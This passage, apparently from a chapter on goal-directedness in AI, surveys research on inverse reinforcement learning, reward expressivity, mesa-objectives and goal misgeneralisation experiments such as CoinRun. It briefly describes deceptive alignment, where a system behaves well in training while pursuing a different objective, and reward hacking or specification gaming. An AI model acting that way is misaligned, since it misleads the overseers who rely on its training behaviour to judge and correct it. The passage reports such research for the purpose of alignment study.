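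All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, on a task that involved planning and building two towers of equal height despite random disturbances, though no model performed it perfectly. GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models on the larger task, so it got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

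The models came out in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a general tendency. The tasks all involved stacking a few blocks, however, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings. Their method also assumes that a small task demands less persistence than a large one, and that the models understand how the small tasks fit together. (The models' written reasoning suggested that they usually did, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.)

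This approach helps with systems that can't affect an outcome. For a mouse beside a black hole, random choice and full use of its abilities lead to the same result, so the score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and the observer has no reason to say that the mouse is trying to reach the hole. But the approach doesn't settle how specific a goal should be, because the researchers choose the goal and state it in the prompt.

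It also measures directedness towards that goal alone. Developers may have fine-tuned a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. A model that stops after one measurement could be following that other goal closely, and its low score would show only that it wasn't pursuing the goal in the prompt. A high score can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with an unwanted goal may perform its assigned tasks well because doing so serves that goal, and that success at those tasks becomes weaker evidence of the intended goal as systems grow more capable.

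## Whether behaviour determines a purpose

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would account for an agent's behaviour. Engineers use the inverse method when a reward is hard to write down. For example, it is easier to show a robot how to load a dishwasher than to decide how many points to deduct for a chipped plate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy, and that a machine that has learned the reward may outperform the person it watched or cope with a new environment.

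MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal the system has. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore gives us a precise way to ask whether behaviour determines a purpose. If it did, only one reward function would fit the system's complete policy.

### Different rewards for the same policy

A reward of zero for everything fits every policy, because all policies then receive the same total and are equally optimal. Early methods excluded this answer by selecting the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Many candidates remain, since doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which policy is optimal.

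Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. We choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, with Φ = 0 where a round ends, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ never changes which policies are optimal. Here Φ gives each situation a number, and γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, the γΦ(s′) from each move cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, which is discounted by one more factor of γ. The only added term left is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The total for every route from the same start changes by this same amount, so the best route is still the best.

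In the five-cell example, with the lamp in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, we can define Φ for each cell as the discounted total that the best route earns from there. Φ is then 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 3 and 0.81 for cell 2, as we calculated earlier, and 0.729 for cell 1.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) | Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 (the lamp) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
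| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 | −0.171 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.81 | −0.154 |

The new reward, R′, gives nothing for reaching the lamp and a penalty for every move away from it. From cell 3, the direct route earns 0.9 under R and 0 under R′. A detour through cell 2 earns 0.729 under R and −0.171 under R′. Both routes earn 0.9 less under R′, so the direct route is better under both rewards. If we choose Φ in the same way for the other positions of the lamp, an observer could explain the agent's moves in all 20 situations by saying either that it likes lamps or that it dislikes moving away from them.

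### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards are consistent with each of several kinds of data. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data and knows how the agent, or the person judging it, turns rewards into choices.

| What the observer sees | What remains open |
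|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every situation | Any reward that makes the same actions best, by whatever margin |
| A policy that makes worse mistakes less often, in a known pattern | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same |
| Comparisons of whole runs by a judge who makes mistakes in a known pattern | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting situation, and rewards for moves that no run can include |
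| Comparisons of parts of runs by the same judge | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Comparisons of parts of runs by a judge who makes no mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards, and the rewards for impossible moves |

Mistakes help an observer measure how strongly an animal prefers one thing to another. A mouse that always goes to the cheese shows that it prefers cheese, but not by how much. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 4, or 1.39, where β measures how closely choices follow the goal. To find the difference itself, the observer needs to know β. If β is 1, the difference is 1.39, and if β is 2, it is 0.69.

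Much of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because any reward that fits most of these kinds of data will do. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose an agent can jump, which lands it in cell A or cell B with equal probability and ends the round, or stay where it is and get nothing. One reward function gives 1 point for either cell, and another gives 5 for A and −3 for B. Jumping earns an average of 1 point under both, so it is the better choice under both. If someone then tilts the floor so that every jump ends in B, jumping is still better under the first function, but staying is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a policy in the original environment puts no limit on the average reward for any action whose results have changed.

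An observer who had also watched the agent on the tilted floor could have told these two rewards apart. Armstrong and Mindermann report a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions can identify the reward up to rescaling and adding a constant. (Adding a constant is harmless only if the task never ends. In the lamp case, an extra point per step would reward the agent for staying away from the lamp.) The result can't hold for rewards that depend on both the start and the end of a move, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same γ. We therefore can't tell whether the agent likes lamps or dislikes moving away from them, however many tilted floors we watch it on.

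Combining different kinds of data also helps, but only if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Within a single environment, most kinds of data allow similar rewards, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. They also warn that real demonstrators' mistakes seldom follow the assumed pattern.

### When the agent may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both parts. At least three descriptions fit the agent that always goes to the lamp:

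- It gains a point for reaching the lamp and always chooses the best action.
- It loses a point for reaching the lamp and always chooses the worst action.
- It gains and loses nothing, and its planner returns this same policy whatever the reward.

For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every action unchanged. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help us tell the two pairs apart, because they make the same predictions in all of them. Any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner.

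If a machine that learns what people want by watching them attributed −R to a person whose reward function is R, and pursued −R competently, it would do the opposite of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals. It shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

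An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Their argument that this doesn't help runs as follows:

1. Given a planner and a reward that fit the policy π, a short extra instruction ("apply p to R") produces π. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) + c₁, where c₁ is small.
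2. Given π, another short instruction ("ignore the reward and follow π") produces the indifferent planner. Its complexity, together with a reward of zero, is at most K(π) + c₂.
3. The description on which the agent wants nothing is therefore at most c₁ + c₂ longer than any other description that fits, including the simplest.

The same reasoning covers the trivial goal of doing exactly what the agent does. Reversing the signs also takes only a short instruction, so R and −R are about equally simple. A penalty for slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy.

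A few extra instructions could still make a description much less probable. If we halve a description's probability for each additional bit, ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. But whether "choose the highest" is shorter than "choose the lowest" depends on the programming language, not on the agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of a person's preferences is much more complex than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This argument is weaker for a small network with a simple task.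 Even if the sensible account is short, though, simplicity is no reason to prefer it to its reversal.

People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she'll probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but we would have to assume that she acts on her preferences and not against them.

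For a trained system, seeking R competently and avoiding −R competently may differ only in notation. Engineers already treat minimising a loss and maximising its negative as the same thing. The difference matters in practice when someone trains a second system to maximise the inferred reward.

### Instructions that no reward can express

Some purposes fit no reward at all, at least of the usual kind. Researchers often assume what they call the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this for Markov rewards, which may depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation, but not on anything earlier. They considered three kinds of task:

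- A set of acceptable policies, such as all those that keep moving in one direction.
- An ordering of policies, in which some are excellent, some are tolerable and some are to be avoided.
- An ordering of runs, such as "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least get halfway in under 20".

For each kind of task, the reward has to give higher totals to whatever the task ranks higher, though an ordering may leave some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues found tasks of all three kinds that no Markov reward can express.

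A small example proves this for sets of policies. An agent moves between two states, A and B, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Its actions don't affect which state comes next. The instruction is to take the same action in both states, and either action will do. V₁₂ is the total value of taking action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and the values of the other policies are written the same way. The acceptable policies are 11 and 22, and the unacceptable ones are 12 and 21.

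Since actions don't affect the next state, the discounted number of visits to each state is the same for every policy. Call these numbers d_A and d_B, and let r_A(1) be the average reward for action 1 in state A, and so on. Then

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = d_A[r_A(1) + r_A(2)] + d_B[r_B(1) + r_B(2)] = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be greater than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can rank the policies this way.

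For example, suppose the agent starts in A, the states alternate and γ is 0.5. Then d_A is 4/3 and d_B is 2/3. If the engineers give a reward of one point for action 1 in either state, V₁₁ is 2, V₁₂ is 4/3, V₂₁ is 2/3 and V₂₂ is 0. One acceptable policy therefore ranks first and the other last. Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state.

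Engineers could meet the same problem if they wanted a chatbot to use either British or American spelling in all its conversations, but didn't mind which. If they score each conversation separately and add up the scores, no scoring rule can rank both consistent policies above the inconsistent ones. They could solve the problem by scoring pairs of conversations together, or by including the earlier spelling in the input. The impossibility therefore depends on what counts as part of the current situation. Abel and colleagues keep to Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning from history-based rewards may be impractical.

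Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Their test uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

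*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports a more general condition, due to Bowling and colleagues. A Markov reward can represent only preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a ranking for every pair of outcomes, which rules out treating happiness and justice as incomparable. Another excludes some attitudes to risk, such as valuing certainty in a way that average reward can't capture. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express an ordering of policies specified in any of three ways.

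These limits mostly concern the standards people use to judge policies. A trained network has only one policy, and a single deterministic policy, such as "use British spelling", is easy to reward.

### Recovering the training goals of language models

Several groups have tried inverse reinforcement learning on language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The researchers then tried to recover this reward by pairing non-toxic text from a trained model with toxic text from the original model, and fitting a score that was higher for the non-toxic text by some margin.

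The recovered score separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic. The researchers also used the recovered scores as rewards in a new round of training. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | With the original reward | With the recovered reward |
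|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million weights | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original for the smaller model. Neither reward had much effect on the larger model, so the close match there is weak evidence. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered score was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect flaws in training.

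Their results also show the ambiguity that the theory predicts. Of the 60 versions of the score they fitted for the smaller model, eight performed similarly well but assigned very different values, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable if the developer wants a useful reward, but it doesn't help establish which reward the model was trained on.

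Finding a toxicity score was also much easier than discovering an unknown goal. The researchers had already sorted the text by toxicity, so the method was almost bound to return some measure of it. They tested the score mainly against toxicity labels, and it agreed with the labels slightly better than the original reward did. The score therefore differed from the original reward, since an exact copy would have made the same mistakes.

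Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and they treat each reply as a single decision. Instead of looking for one set of weights, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable different weights are, given pairs of replies from a model before and after training. If θ stands for the weights and Δφ for the difference in features between two replies, the probability of preferring the trained model's reply is

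1/(1 + e^(−αθ·Δφ)),

where α is a fixed number. As more pairs come in, the range of plausible weights should shrink. The researchers report that it did, and that training with the resulting average reward reduced toxicity about as well as training with the original. They also tested the method on training for helpfulness.

Some ambiguity can remain even as the range shrinks. Suppose the trained model's replies are always one unit more polite and one unit shorter than the original model's. With α = 1, politeness and brevity weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all predict a preference for the trained reply with probability 0.88. For a reply that is one unit shorter but no more polite, the three predictions are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.73. More pairs like the first ones would determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them.

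Bou and colleagues measure the range by its volume, which shrinks here because the sum becomes more certain. They also use an approximation that treats the weights as independent, which can make each weight look far more certain than it is. In a simplified version of the example, suppose each weight has a variance of 1 before the data arrive, and the data then measure the sum with a variance of about 0.01. The approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.01 instead of the correct 0.5 or so. The researchers separately test the method by adding irrelevant keywords to prompts and checking whether its uncertainty increases. This can reveal a false clue that someone has thought to test.

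*IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive form of inverse reinforcement learning to detect and mitigate reward hacking, or specification gaming. For that use, a method has to find a goal that the developers did not intend and may not have guessed. The experiments on toxicity give little evidence that it can, because the researchers already knew the goal and chose their data accordingly.

### Consequences for the three views

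Supporters of the purpose-free view can take these results as confirmation that a policy does not contain one particular purpose, and that someone who has the complete policy can predict the system without choosing one. This includes the jumping agent, whose two possible rewards diverge once the floor tilts. If the agent can detect the tilt, the tilt is part of its input and the policy already covers it. If it can't, it will go on jumping whichever reward we attribute to it. In practice, though, an observer has seen only part of the policy, so the choice of reward can change the prediction.

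On the historical view, the engineers can look up the reward they used, as with the two scoring rules for cell 5. Doing so settles whether training rewarded the agent for reaching the lamp or penalised it for moving away, and it rules out −R. It doesn't show that the trained system represents either reward.

If observers attribute purposes, several attributions can be equally good. Dennett's procedure starts by assuming that a system is rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply that kind of assumption. That assumption rules out the agent that hates lamps and always chooses badly, and "one point for the lamp" is easier to use than a list of fines. But an observer who considers only Markov rewards may miss useful patterns. If engineers trained a thousand chatbots and each settled on one spelling, "it picks a spelling and keeps to it" would describe them all, even though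 no reward that scores each conversation separately expresses that pattern.

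## Whether the training objective tells us what was learned

An observer can't identify a single reward function from a system's behaviour alone. The engineers who trained the system know its training objective, but they can't always use it to predict what the system will do in new situations. Experiments published since 2021 show that trained systems sometimes stop serving their training objective in such situations, even when the objective was the right one and the systems did well in training.

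### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what a designer or training procedure optimised a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, including systems that aren't optimisers and so have no goal.

Training selects between systems using the base objective, which is the training objective. If the selected system is itself an optimiser, it selects between its own possible outputs using its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because one search has produced another beneath it.) The behavioural objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from what the system does. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so "a set of behavioural objectives" would be more accurate.

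The base objective, the mesa-objective and the goal an observer attributes to a system can all differ. Suppose the engineers give the five-cell agent a point for reaching the lamp, and it learns to plan routes to cell 5, but a fault makes it stop in cell 4 whenever the lamp is in cell 1. The base objective is to reach the lamp, and the mesa-objective is to reach cell 5. An observer who watched the agent only with the lamp in cell 1 would conclude that its goal was to reach cell 4.

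Hubinger and colleagues use these terms to distinguish two problems. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. They call a system robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on all kinds of input, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data. A pseudo-aligned system will follow its mesa-objective where the two objectives differ.

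### Whether a network can share a reward function

Some critics reply that it makes no sense to ask whether a mesa-objective agrees with a base objective, because they apply to different things. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is

J(θ) = E_θ[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

the average discounted reward that a network with weights θ collects. J takes a list of weights and returns a number. An agent that plans routes needs a function that takes a route, or the place where it ends, and returns a number. The agent can't use J to choose a route, and the training procedure can't use the agent's function to choose weights.

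This is correct, but the reward function R, which supplies the terms of J, does apply to situations and actions, so we can compare it with an agent's goal. If one robot turns metal into paperclips and another turns it into staples, their goals conflict because both concern the same metal, even though each robot chooses between its own actions.

Comparing the training objective with the agent's goal requires matching the variables in the reward function to the agent's internal states. A reward function for reaching a lamp uses the lamp's position from the game's variables, while the agent has only an internal state formed from its input. A state that occurred whenever the lamp was present in training may turn out to occur with anything bright. We could avoid this matching by asking instead whether the agent collects as much reward as possible in every situation. Agreement with the objective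 would then be a fact about the agent's policy, which supporters of the purpose-free view could accept without mentioning an internal goal.

Turner, who regards reward as a signal for updating weights, objects to dividing alignment into inner and outer. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a loss function to a chisel that shapes a network, rather than a goal the network should adopt. He argues that complete inner alignment on one kind of goal seems difficult and unnecessary, and that nobody has observed it. A parent may praise a child for brushing her teeth without wanting her to become an adult who brushes for praise. On this view, engineers should choose a reward for its effects on the network, and a difference between the reward and what the network ends up pursuing isn't a failure in itself.

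### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they called the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

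Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A score alone could have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

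The agents' behaviour depended heavily on where the coin had been in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go to it in the test, and more random levels strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Every version of the experiment rewarded the agents for getting the coin. The versions differed in whether training included situations where going to the coin and going to the end of the level required different moves.

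Langosco and colleagues also tested what the original agent had learned to do instead of going to the coin. Its behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall", so they made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

PPO trains a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps calculate the updates but doesn't choose the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and then fell as it continued. So a reward for collecting coins produced one component that moved the agent right and another that gave its highest estimates beside a wall. Anyone who took the critic's estimates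 as a guide to the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

These results fit the purpose-free view better than the phrase "goal misgeneralisation" suggests. The description "moves right and avoids obstacles" is short, predicts the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall, and doesn't mention any outcome the agent is trying to bring about. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean one attributed to the agent, and say their work doesn't show a learned search.

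"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy qualifies if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent hypotheses predict its path better than the device hypotheses do. On a simple grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it joined a memorised route. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. For CoinRun, they relied on their own judgement of what the agent appeared to be doing.

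### Mazes, coloured shapes and keys

The same group trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing coins in the last fifth of a level had been enough to teach agents to collect coins anywhere, so engineers can't assume that the same amount of variety will be enough for every task.

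In another maze, the agent trained with a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which excluded cases where the only way to the gem led through the line. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

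*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the preference for colour and uses the term "goal misgeneralization" under the same condition. The researchers trained 100 agents from different random starting points, in smaller mazes without dead ends. Trained agents needed an average of 4 steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for a random agent, so they were clearly competent, whichever object they should have chosen.

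The last experiment, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, used keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

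"Collects keys" describes this behaviour better than "opens chests". Attributing a goal explains more here than it does in CoinRun, because it accounts for routes through many different mazes that we could not predict from a fixed direction, and it helps to make sense of the attempts to reach the inventory. On Butlin's historical account, however, training kept the habit of collecting keys because keys led to open chests. We cannot infer from the reward, or from the reason the habit persisted in training, that the agent will go on collecting keys when it has no use for them.

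### Training for one goal and then another

Most current systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how earlier stages affect later behaviour. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, with a reward of 1 for the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained for one goal each, and 96 trained for one goal and then another. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs, with 100 runs per pair. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

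The researchers first asked whether the agents' choices formed any consistent pattern, since training had never required them to choose between objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C. A must then score 2 higher than C, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

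Shape generally affected the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent chose colour over shape. Both groups used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, so such networks do not always favour the same feature. The difference may come from the particular colours and shapes or from the details of training.

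Agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training for a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the result considerably.

Brown and Young built a model that reproduces these effects. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training for a goal raises the goal's total value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. In a simplified version, all features are equally salient and start with a value of 0, and training always raises the goal's total value to 4.

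| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red diamond already has a value of 2 because it is red. The second stage adds only 2 more, which red and diamond share equally, so diamond ends with 1. If the first goal had been a black cross, a red diamond would have started from 0, and diamond would have ended with 2. The order of training also affects which object the agent prefers when it later meets a cross and a diamond in a new colour. If it trained for the red cross first, it prefers the cross by odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the times that it goes to either object, even though its most recent training was for a diamond.

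Differences in salience make the division unequal. In the model, salience affects both how fast training changes a feature's value and how strongly that feature influences choices. If crosses are twice as salient as red, training for a red cross gives the cross a value of 3.2 and red a value of 0.8.

The full model also allows training for one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters jointly to all 298 agents in a larger set that included agents trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last objective did worse, but one that used both objectives and ignored their order did almost as well as the full model. Order therefore matters for some pairs of goals but accounts for little of the variation overall.

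The experiments used small mazes, one type of network, one learning algorithm and a single random starting point for each agent, so the results may not carry over to language models. They do show that the final training objective can be a poor summary of what a system has learned, while a record of all the objectives can predict its preferences quite well. To make those predictions, Brown and Young also had to know how salient each feature was, which they could learn only by observing trained agents' behaviour.

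### Training stories

In 2021 Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed that developers should write a "training story" for a system. One part, the training goal, states what algorithm they hope the system will learn and why that algorithm would be good. The other, the training rationale, explains why they expect training to produce this algorithm rather than another. "Classifies cats" wouldn't be an adequate training goal because it describes only behaviour, whereas "classifies cats by the visual cues that people use" partly describes how the system should work.

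Hubinger thinks a specification of behaviour is too weak because many different algorithms can satisfy it in every case developers can check. A cat classifier that uses ears and whiskers and one that uses the sofas in the background may both label every test photograph correctly. He particularly worries about deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with a different objective behaves well during training but isn't robustly aligned. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish such a system from the intended one.

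In a training story for CoinRun, the developers might have written that the agent should locate the coin in the image and plan a route to it. They would then have had to explain why training would produce this algorithm rather than one that keeps moving right. They would probably have noticed that nothing in the training levels favoured the first algorithm over the second, and they could have moved some of the coins before training began.

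This is a useful discipline, but it doesn't show that a policy is an incomplete description of behaviour. "Gets the coin in every possible level" is a strong specification, and the agent that ran past the coin fails it. But nobody can check every level, and knowing the algorithm can help developers predict behaviour in the levels they haven't checked. A description of an algorithm doesn't have to include a purpose either. "Uses whiskers and ears" describes a mechanism, and developers could verify it without deciding whether the classifier is trying to do anything. For a large language model, though, the intended algorithm may be too complex for developers to state in any detail.

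### Barnett's argument

Dividing alignment into inner and outer problems suggests a convenient way to share out the work. Some researchers could look for a reward function that captures what people want. Others could look for a training method that makes a system pursue whatever reward function they give it, which looks like a purely technical task that requires no knowledge of human values. Matthew Barnett argued in 2020 that no such method is possible. *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, includes a summary by the researcher Rohin Shah. The argument runs roughly as follows:

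1. Training gives a system rewards only for situations that occur in training.
2. Many reward functions agree on all those situations and disagree on others.
3. A training method must therefore lead to some ways of generalising and not others.
4. Which way is correct depends on what people want in the new situations, and the rewards given in training don't contain this information.
5. So a method that generalises correctly must get information about what people want from somewhere else.

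The five-cell example, where a point for reaching the lamp and a point for reaching cell 5 produce the same training record, shows why better engineering can't avoid the problem. Suppose we put the lamp in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, and the training method produces an agent that moves left with probability p. The probability of the correct move is p if the engineers meant the lamp and 1 − p if they meant cell 5. These two probabilities average ½ for every method, so a method can do better for one reward function only by doing worse for the other.

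However, the fourth step confuses the rewards given in training with the function that calculates them. The function "one point for the lamp" determines which move is better when the lamp is in cell 1. The engineers could run it with the lamp in more positions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved some of the coins, and the function would supply the missing rewards. So for a simple game with an accurate reward function, the information about which move is better is available, but training hasn't used it.

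For most real tasks, the reward function is unreliable in new situations. A toxicity classifier returns a number even for text in a language it has never processed, but developers wouldn't accept that number as a judgement about the text. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, there is no reward where nobody is present. Barnett's conclusion holds in these cases, because someone has to decide what the reward should have been.

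A small amount of information can be enough. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places and gave it no rewards there. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and showed a person a typical high-scoring image for each. The person chose the coin image. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

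One answer was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two. A person would need to answer 16 yes-or-no questions to choose among all 65,536 deterministic policies that fit the training record in the lamp case. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how much its developers' knowledge of the problem contributed to the choice of candidates.

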